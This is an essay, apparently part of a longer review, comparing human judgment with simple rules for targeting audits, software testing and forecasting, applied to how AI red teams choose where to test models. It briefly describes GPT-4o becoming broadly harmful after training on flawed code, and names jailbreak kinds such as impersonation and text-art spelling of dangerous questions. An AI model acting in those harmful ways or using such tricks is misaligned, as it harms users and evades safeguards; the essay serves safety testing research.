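Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. The tax authority then agreed to let a formula choose about half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, describe how they built it from ten warning signs. Four were discrepancies, such as a firm declaring lower sales than its customs records imply. The other six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The risk score was a weighted sum over four years of tax returns:

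score = Σₜ vₜ × (w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ₜ)

Each x is the size of one warning sign in year t. A discrepancy counts from one to ten depending on its size, and an anomaly counts as one if the firm is in the most extreme tenth. The v's give recent years slightly more weight. The researchers chose the w's by judgment, which makes the score one of Dawes's improper linear models. They gave discrepancies more weight than anomalies because a firm may have an odd profit margin only because it is badly run. They also tried a random forest, which predicted past evasion about as accurately but was much harder to explain to inspectors.

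*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors selected audits better than the score did. Audits that the score selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The score also did not reduce corruption. Supporters of fixed rules often hope that they will, because an official who cannot choose the target has less to offer in return for a bribe.

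The size of the gap differs between versions of the paper. The 2022 draft, which used incomplete results, found similar rates of evasion under the two methods, while Bachas and colleagues put the difference at 89% in another version of the later abstract. The score did not do better overall in any of these versions. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), have since rerun the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper, which confirms the calculations but not the choices behind them.

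### Why the inspectors did better

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* offers three explanations: the limits of the data, the complexity of the task and the inspectors' expertise.

The data were limited. Records from customs, state contracts or trading partners existed for only about 28% of taxpayers, and the tax authority had digitised few past audit results. Czajka, Sarr and Stein found in *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity* that 88.6% of Senegal's largest firms gave incomplete information about their suppliers. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

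A preliminary result in the 2022 draft supports this explanation. Choosing firms by the score was more likely to uncover evasion than letting inspectors choose when the firms had outside records, but less likely when they didn't. If that pattern held in the final data, it would make sense to use the score where the records are good and otherwise rely on the inspectors.

A tax audit also takes much longer than a restaurant inspection. A team may spend weeks at the firm and keep requesting documents for up to a year, and ten indicators can capture only a little of what it might find. Inspectors specialise by industry or district, so they hear things that never reach a database. An earlier presentation, *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), called this "soft info" and listed its drawbacks as possible misjudgment, bias and corruption.

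However, the trial's design may explain part of the inspectors' lead. They could see which cases came from "new methods" and could put more effort into their own. They started fewer of the audits the score had selected, even among firms of similar size, and Brockmeyer writes in another abstract that observable differences between the cases cannot explain the lower rate. Once an audit starts, inspectors probably also investigate more thoroughly if they believe in the case.

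The inspectors also chose larger firms, which declared 53% more turnover on average than those the score chose. The score treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk, so it favoured smaller firms. But a large firm that hides a given share of its income owes more than a small one that hides the same share. If the aim was to recover as much money as possible, a better rule would have estimated the amount at stake rather than how suspicious a firm looked.

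Officials' local knowledge does not always help. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared officials with algorithms at valuing property for tax in Senegal's capital. The algorithms were more accurate, and fully rule-based valuations were better than ones that mixed rules with officials' judgment. The researchers attributed the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than to collusion. Valuing a building is a narrower task than deciding whom to audit, and there is less for an insider to know.

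With better records, a formula can also improve on tax inspectors' choices. Using population-wide data on Italian sole traders, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate is calculated from past audits, not a field trial, so it doesn't allow for inspectors who ignore the new cases. It suggests that a formula can be valuable even when people still choose 90% of the audits.

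People may also be useful for assigning cases once the cases are chosen. In a trial in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that the share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when an automated system, rather than managers, assigned them to analysts. The managers had been giving the complex cases to experienced analysts. A red team could let a formula choose the targets and its leader choose who attacks each one.

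### Faults in software

Software is closer to AI than restaurants or tax returns are, and its faults cluster heavily. Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005), in *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems*, studied two large industrial systems, one over 17 successive releases and the other over nine. They fitted a regression that predicted the number of faults in each file of the next release from factors such as the file's size and age, whether it had changed, and how many faults it had before. On average across the releases, the 20% of files with the highest predictions contained 83% of the faults later detected, about four times as many as a random 20% would contain.

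Ranking the files by size alone did nearly as well. The largest 20% contained 73% of the faults in one system and 74% in the other. But large files hold more code and take longer to test, so these results are less impressive than they sound. When the researchers ranked files in one of the systems by predicted faults per line, the top 20% contained 62% of the faults in a much smaller share of the code. A team whose testing costs depend on the number of lines might prefer that ranking. In AI testing, a long agent task can cost far more to run than a short prompt, so failures found per dollar is probably a better measure than failures found per test.

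Even an accurate prediction may not change what people do. Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed a bug-prediction algorithm across Google (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013). It scored files by how often and how recently developers had fixed bugs in them, and flagged the worst files when someone proposed a change to the code. The researchers found no identifiable change in developers' behavior. A warning that a file has a history of bugs gives its developer no guidance on what to do, and under this kind of rule, fixing another bug makes the file's score worse.

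Google's developers were already working on the flagged files, so the warning could at most make them more careful. A red team can use a ranking to decide where to run its next 200 tests, as a health inspector can use one to decide where to inspect. The Google result therefore gives more reason to doubt the value of sending risk scores to a model's builders than to its testers.

### How the cases differ

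| | What the rule had | What people knew besides | Places that neither side picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston restaurants | Each restaurant's past violations, plus Yelp data for the complex rule | Distances and impressions from earlier visits | Not checked |
| Senegal tax audits | Tax returns, with outside records for about 28% of taxpayers | Their industry or district, and "soft info" about firms | A random sample, for desk audits only |
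| Software files | Size, age, changes and past faults of every file | No human guesses to compare | Went through ordinary testing |

The rules did well where they had records of what they were predicting. Boston had about nine years of violations, which inspectors found using much the same criteria each time, and the software teams had the faults from earlier releases. Senegal's score relied on indirect signs of evasion, with few past audits to show which signs mattered. A red team with thousands of graded responses from earlier versions of a chatbot is in a similar position to Boston. A team testing a new kind of agent, with a handful of results and some suspicions, is closer to Senegal's position, and its experienced testers probably deserve more of the budget.

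The random sample in Senegal is the feature most worth copying. The 2022 draft gives its size as 10% of desk audits (which inspectors do from the office) in one place and 20% in another. The random cases carried the same label as those selected by score, so inspectors could not tell them apart. Comparing the two groups would therefore show how well the score predicts evasion, and inspectors' preference for their own cases would not affect the result. Boston had no such sample, and AI red teams rarely keep one.

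## How well experts forecast, including AI researchers on AI results

Unlike the inspectors in Boston and Senegal, who only had to choose where to go, forecasters have to assign a probability to each possibility. Others can then check both how well they rank the possibilities and how accurate their probabilities are. Psychologists have checked political experts' forecasts this way since the 1980s, and computer scientists have recently begun to check those of AI researchers.

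### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be good at one and poor at the other.

In the earlier example, 20 of 200 prompts would fail. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every prompt a 10% chance of failing. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the prompts do fail, but they don't help in choosing what to test because they rank all prompts equally. A second forecaster gives 60% to each of the 20 prompts that will fail and 50% to each of the others. These forecasts are badly calibrated, but they rank every prompt that will fail above every prompt that won't.

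| | Always 10% | The tester from the earlier example | 60% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.241 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Lift from testing 20 prompts | 1 on average | 3 | 10 |

The Brier score mixes the two abilities. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that group k has nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and a share oₖ of those events happen. With ō as the base rate:

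Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term penalizes poor calibration, the second rewards discrimination, and the third depends only on the base rate. The first forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.09, and the second scores 0.241 − 0.09 + 0.09.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. Anyone with a record of the second forecaster's predictions could learn to read "60%" as near certainty and "50%" as almost no chance, but relabelling the first forecaster's predictions would not help. A red team choosing its next 200 tests needs discrimination, while calibration matters more to a developer deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to release a model.

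### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasters and reported it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The project took almost 20 years because he had to wait for the outcomes. A typical question listed three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The questions were about events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside each expert's field, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses the data.

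The experts were overconfident. Tetlock recalled in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that when they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that algorithms that assumed the recent past would continue were more accurate than the experts. More elaborate statistical models, which predict a quantity partly from its own past values, beat the experts by far more. Collins concludes that a political observer who knows the base rates should simply predict the most common outcome.

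Tetlock claims that experts know less than they think on some kinds of question and struggle to beat very simple benchmarks on others. He says he doesn't believe experts are useless, though many people have taken the book to show that. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and remembered their mistakes, had better calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because the study had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part.

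The long horizon probably also reduced the experts' accuracy. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone does much better than chance on five-year questions, and that the few who do still don't beat simple extrapolation. Red teamers usually predict the results of tests run within days, so these findings are probably too pessimistic for red teaming.

### How tournaments improved human forecasts

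Between 2011 and 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with five research programmes and more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method outperformed a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

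The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to estimate what helped. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for a gain of roughly 10%. Training, which included teaching people to start from base rates as a simple predictor would, gave about another 10%. Working in teams or prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) also gave about 10%. The largest gain, 35% over plain averaging, came from a better formula for combining the forecasts.

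That formula makes the crowd's average more extreme. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and so stays cautious, but different people know different parts, which makes the average too cautious. A simple version of the correction is:

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This can greatly improve a Brier score, but it doesn't change the order of the candidates, because a higher average always produces a higher result. A red team that only wants a ranking wouldn't benefit from this step, though it could still benefit from averaging several testers' independent guesses.

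The project also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Meehl had warned that the best clinician in a study may just be the luckiest. If luck explained the superforecasters' accuracy, it should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but Tetlock and colleagues found that it didn't. In the Edge class, Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. Forecasting skill can therefore be real and lasting, but it took many scored questions to find the people who had it. A red team that never scores its testers' predictions can't tell which testers to rely on.

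All of these gains are measured against other people's forecasts, so they don't show how a base-rate rule would have done on the same questions. Geopolitics is also unusually hard for formulas. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls it "algorithm-unfriendly", because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable.

### People and AI systems on the same questions

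AI systems now forecast general events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares the two on questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics, and questions taken from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a preliminary ranking on the data questions alone, where looking up figures and base rates helps most, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

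Earlier in 2026 the superforecasters still led by 70.6% to 67.9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Those percentages are on the institute's Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50% on this scale. The useless forecaster who gave every prompt a 10% chance of failing would score 70%, purely because failures were rare in that example. Scores from different sets of questions can therefore be compared only after adjusting for difficulty.

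ForecastBench must make such an adjustment because its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answer newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing new systems with an old human baseline. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it quotes a forecaster who worries that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. The first objection is sound, and the institute lists it among its own caveats.

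A newer contest avoids the problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Choosing good forecasters matters for bots as well as people, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

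ForecastBench forecasters can also be compared with a very simple rule, copying the market price. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post from August 2026, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than this rule and that none demonstrably did better. The rule is easy to apply, but the price it copies already combines many people's judgments. Still, a forecaster who cannot improve on a readily available price adds little, even if they do better than other forecasters.

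### When intuition deserves trust

Some professionals have excellent intuition, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) tries to identify which ones. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuitions work, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

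"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" defines skilled intuition as recognition. For example, nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviews about specific cases revealed the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Recognition of this kind requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, whereas public information that reliably predicted a share price would already be in the price. The person also needs enough practice with good feedback to learn the cues. Long-range political forecasting lacks the necessary regularity, in their view, which is why Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

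People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, which made his intuition seem right again and again.

Feeling confident is poor evidence that either condition holds. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. People often feel confident because a story is coherent, even when little evidence supports it.

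Skill can also be narrow. Auditors may be expert at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals.

### How red teaming measures up

Red teaming partly meets the first condition. Failures cluster, as the large gap between Claude Fable 5.2's results on mathematics and on vision showed, so there are cues to learn. But near-identical prompts often give different results, and developers replace or patch models every few months. A tester may have just learned one model's weaknesses when developers replace it with a model that has different ones. Some cues probably stay useful longer than others. For example, a general sense that models struggle with images is likely to outlast knowledge of a particular wording that gets past a filter.

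The second condition is harder to judge. A tester who attacks a chatbot sees the response within seconds and can try hundreds of attacks in a week, which is more practice than most professions offer. But this is mainly practice in eliciting failures. Ranking places by risk also requires learning what would have happened in the places nobody tested, and ordinary red teaming provides no feedback about those.

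Suppose a tester believes that long conversations are the weak point and spends all 100 tests on them. Twenty of them produce failures, which seems to confirm the belief. If short prompts with images would have failed 40 times in 100, the tester can't learn that from these results. The tester could repeat this for years and grow more confident without discovering the mistake.

Even the quick feedback can mislead, since a few clean responses may hide a failure. A tester who keeps attacking a favourite target until something breaks also helps bring about the predicted result, much as the typhoid doctor and Dawes's waiter did.

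By Kahneman and Klein's criteria, experienced red teamers probably deserve considerable trust on how to attack a chosen target, but much less on which of many targets is weakest. Nobody has tested this directly. Running a random sample of the candidates that testers rejected, and showing the testers the results, would be a fairly easy way to improve their feedback.

Klein adds that real experts can often recognise when a situation is unlike anything they have seen. A tester who notices that a new model behaves strangely has learned that past failure rates may no longer apply, even before knowing where the model will fail.

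### AI researchers predicting AI results

Researchers who build and test AI systems have to guess which experiments will work, and this is close to guessing where a system will fail. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such guesses in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two jailbreaking methods, and removed the results. Forecasters had to pick the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks in the original paper.

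Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people on each pair. They worked on topics they knew, such as reasoning or alignment, and spent an average of nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 27 (60.0%), but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so some of the improvement is luck.

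The researchers hardly agreed with one another either. On average, 75.1% of individual answers matched the majority of five. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because a majority always includes at least three of them. Mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled the researchers. A red teamer could make a similar mistake by preferring an ingenious attack to a dull one.

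Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a search tool for papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the researchers' majority, though that lead could plausibly be luck. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 without the training did about as well as chance, and that difference is far too large to be luck. A long record of outcomes evidently contains information that a capable model doesn't use by default, and few researchers ever see that many of their own guesses scored.

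Wen and colleagues compared the researchers' forecasts with only one simple baseline, chance. They did not report how a rule such as "pick the newer idea" would have done on the 45 pairs. It might have done well, because each pair came from a single paper and papers usually report that their own new method wins. They did check whether their system was just relying on cues like this, and its accuracy depended little on which idea was newer. They also tested it on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas. It was right on 21 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

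Intuition can fail badly on a new kind of AI behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey did not compare their judgments with a simple rule, and the ratings can't be given Brier scores because they aren't probabilities. Betley and colleagues also ran the survey after finding a striking result, so it is a poor sample of AI results in general. Still, it suggests that a red team's list of candidate failures can miss real ones, because few teams would have thought to ask a coding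 model about its views on humanity.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same background evidence about 100 AI-related advances. People correctly answered 73.0% of yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They also chose the correct method behind the advance from a short list 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o.

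The human result may overstate how well people forecast. The advances had already happened when the participants answered, and although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, people who follow AI may half-remember a result without realising it. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. But newer models did no better on the yes/no questions about the full set of events from eight sciences, where none of the six models tested, including GPT-5.4, scored above 52.6%.

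Wu and colleagues compared simple baselines with the models but not with people. Always answering "no" was right 57.0% of the time on the full set, better than every model. For predicting when an advance would appear, always giving the average date of the events also beat every model, although no forecaster could have known that average beforehand. People's 73.0% accuracy is far enough above 57.0% that they would probably have beaten the "no" rule, but nobody scored that rule on the same 100 events.

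The gap between 48.9% in one study and 73.0% in the other is probably due in large part to differences in the questions. Wen and colleagues asked people to choose between two ideas that were both good enough for someone to test, while many of Wu and colleagues' yes/no questions contrasted a real advance with an altered version of it. Ranking plausible failures seems closer to Wen and colleagues' task.

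In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject expertise thus gave no clear advantage over general forecasting skill, but the comparison does not show whether either group could beat a simple extrapolation. The institute also surveys AI experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Neither the panel's forecasts for later years nor those of a simple rule can be scored yet, because the outcomes are not known.

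Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he spoke to doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, that year. AI has since solved one. Red teamers who share this bias will overlook dangerous abilities because they assume the model doesn't have them yet, and a past failure rate won't correct this mistake if earlier models lacked those abilities.

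## Experiments on whether people can tell what a model will get wrong

Several experiments have shown people a question and asked how likely a model is to answer it correctly. This tests whether people can predict a model's failures more directly than asking them which of two research ideas will work. Most participants were members of the public rather than red teamers, and most of the failures were wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but these experiments are still the closest tests so far of red teamers' intuitions about where to look for failures.

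### A guessing game with GPT-4

Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, turned the task into an online game. Players read 28 questions, from the capital of France to the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. For each one, they gave the probability that GPT-4, as OpenAI first released it, would answer correctly. The game scores each guess by its log loss:

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

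A lower loss is better, and a player who always answers 50% gets 0.69 on every question. Carlini's results page lists the other players' average loss on each question. That average was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, the exceptions being those about the capital of France and an integral. Across all the questions, it averaged about 1.40, twice the loss from always answering 50%.

Log loss punishes confident mistakes very heavily. A player who is almost certain and wrong loses 6.9 points, so someone who was almost certain every time and right on 80% of the questions would average about 1.38. Despite their poor score, the players may have been fairly good at telling GPT-4's successes from its failures but far too sure of themselves. Their guesses could then still be useful to a red team that only needs to rank questions by how likely the model is to fail. The questions may also have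 been unusually hard to guess, since Carlini asks visitors to submit ones that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses.

### Generalizing from one answer

Testers usually have a few results to work from. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people infer from such results. Each participant in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

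People rarely revised their estimates when the pairs of questions were random, so Vafa and colleagues increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the tested model's first answer was right. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so people apparently find a mistake more informative than a success. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change their expectations about a question on metabolism.

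Predicting how a model will do on a question from its answers to similar ones is an informal version of the similarity predictor described earlier, and it can produce badly wrong predictions. People who saw Llama 2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a short arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. The same model kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle and failed on an almost identical one.

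These mistakes can do more harm when the model is more capable. Suppose a weak model can do only arithmetic, while a strong one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who see the weak model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. People who see the strong model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equally often about each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

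Vafa and colleagues measured this effect with a weighted score for each question:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability the person gives to its being right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. They divided the average by its maximum, so a perfect guesser scores 1. Each α corresponds to someone who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

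| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence in settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

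The reversal is very small, though, and it rests on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. On those questions, they would have given both GPT-4 and the far weaker Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. Someone who expected every model to fail every question would score nearly 1. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people trust stronger models too much. Like Carlini's game, it doesn't show how well they would rank questions by risk.

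### Are hard questions hard for everyone?

The most natural cue for ranking questions is how hard they seem. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked participants, mostly non-experts, how hard various questions would be for people. The researchers used the answers to put five kinds of task (sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing) on a common difficulty scale, then tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023.

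Accuracy fell as questions became harder for humans, for nearly every model and task, so apparent difficulty is a useful warning sign. But the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A red team that chose hard questions for its tests would find many failures but miss those on easy questions, where users are least prepared for them.

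In another part of the study, participants judged whether models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, and were reasonably reliable only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. This is a further problem for testers' intuition, because testers can't learn from failures they don't notice.

On easy questions, newer models can be more accurate in the categories where people are less accurate. Kelly and colleagues compared people with 18 recent models across 19 subcategories of questions, and human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%), where the models averaged 98%, and most accurate on vision (84%), where the models averaged 83%. Anyone who tested the categories people found hardest first would have tested them in roughly the wrong order. However, the questions were all meant to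 be easy for people, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human responses to mistakes by the person answering, so human accuracy here may reflect little more than how easily people slip up.

When questions vary more in difficulty, people's mistakes still partly predict models' mistakes. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, each of which three people had also tried. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three people got right and 17.8% of the 43 that all three missed. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of those 43.

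Making a question easier for people does not always make it easier for a model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a set of "unpuzzles", well-known mathematical and logical puzzles rewritten so that the answer is trivial. Models that could reason at length still failed on simple tasks, in part because they relied on statistical shortcuts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) warns that human difficulty labels may become less accurate at showing which problems are hard for models, because models that reason at length solve more and more of the problems that people struggle with.

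### Scientists who knew what was predictable

The best evidence for human judgment comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study with 405 much harder questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. A typical question describes an experiment's set-up and measurements and asks for the outcome. Without web search, fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly. Experts working in their own subfields answered about 20% correctly.

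The experts and the models also rated each question from 1 to 5 on three scales: their confidence in their answer, the question's difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how they rated their confidence or the question's feasibility.

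The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy, which was higher on questions the experts had rated feasible than on those they had rated difficult. The models' own ratings had no consistent relationship with their accuracy. So a red team looking for a model's failures would have done better to ask an expert than to ask the model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar weakness in models' ratings on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success.

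The experts in *SciPredict*, however, rated the questions while answering them and were not trying to predict how the models would do. Their ratings applied to models too, probably because some of the difficulty lay in the questions themselves. A physicist and a language model can both work out a result that follows from established principles, but both have to guess if it depends on facts that nobody has measured. Such ratings are less likely to help with failures whose causes are specific to machines, such as misreading text in an image.

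The study also did not compare the experts' ratings with a simple rule. Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on those that required a number, so a rule based only on question format might have reproduced part of the experts' ordering. The published results do not show how much the experts' ratings would have added to such a rule.

### Intuition trained on human mistakes

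Someone who is good at predicting other people's mistakes may be bad at predicting a machine's. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that life experience teaches us where people go wrong. Human errors cluster at the edges of what someone knows, get more common with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. For example, someone who cannot do calculus will usually make several mistakes in it, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes come at seemingly random times, do not cluster around particular topics, and are made with as much confidence as correct answers.

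Experiments support the idea that people expect models to be more like people than they are. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked participants to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to other participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's abilities to be correlated. They kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it, and they were slow to learn an agent's strengths and weaknesses. This is a serious handicap in deciding where to test, because testers need to find specific weaknesses in systems that are otherwise strong.

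Models' mistakes cluster, but in places that look strange to people. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested were far worse at vision than at mathematics.

How much models' errors differ from people's depends on the task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday cause and effect, and found that people and models tended to get similar questions wrong. The strongest models were more accurate than people (GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, people 71%), but their answers were also less like people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared the wrong answers that people and models gave to the same visual puzzles, and found that weaker models' errors were easier to tell from human ones. Stronger models may therefore fail on different questions from people but give more human-looking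 wrong answers. For a red team choosing where to test, knowing which questions a model will fail is more useful than knowing what its wrong answers will look like.

Schneier and Sanders note that some of the best jailbreaks resemble tricks that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that a request is a joke. Others would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of text characters. A tester's social intuition should help more with the first kind of attack than the second, and it may generally help more with eliciting failures than with ranking them.

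The argument holds for laypeople guessing about easy questions but not for scientists judging hard ones. Professional red teamers have an advantage over both groups because they have spent years watching models fail. A tester who knows about the unpuzzles would predict that a model might fail on a familiar riddle with a trivial answer. None of these studies measured how much this experience improves predictions.

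### Teaching people where a model fails

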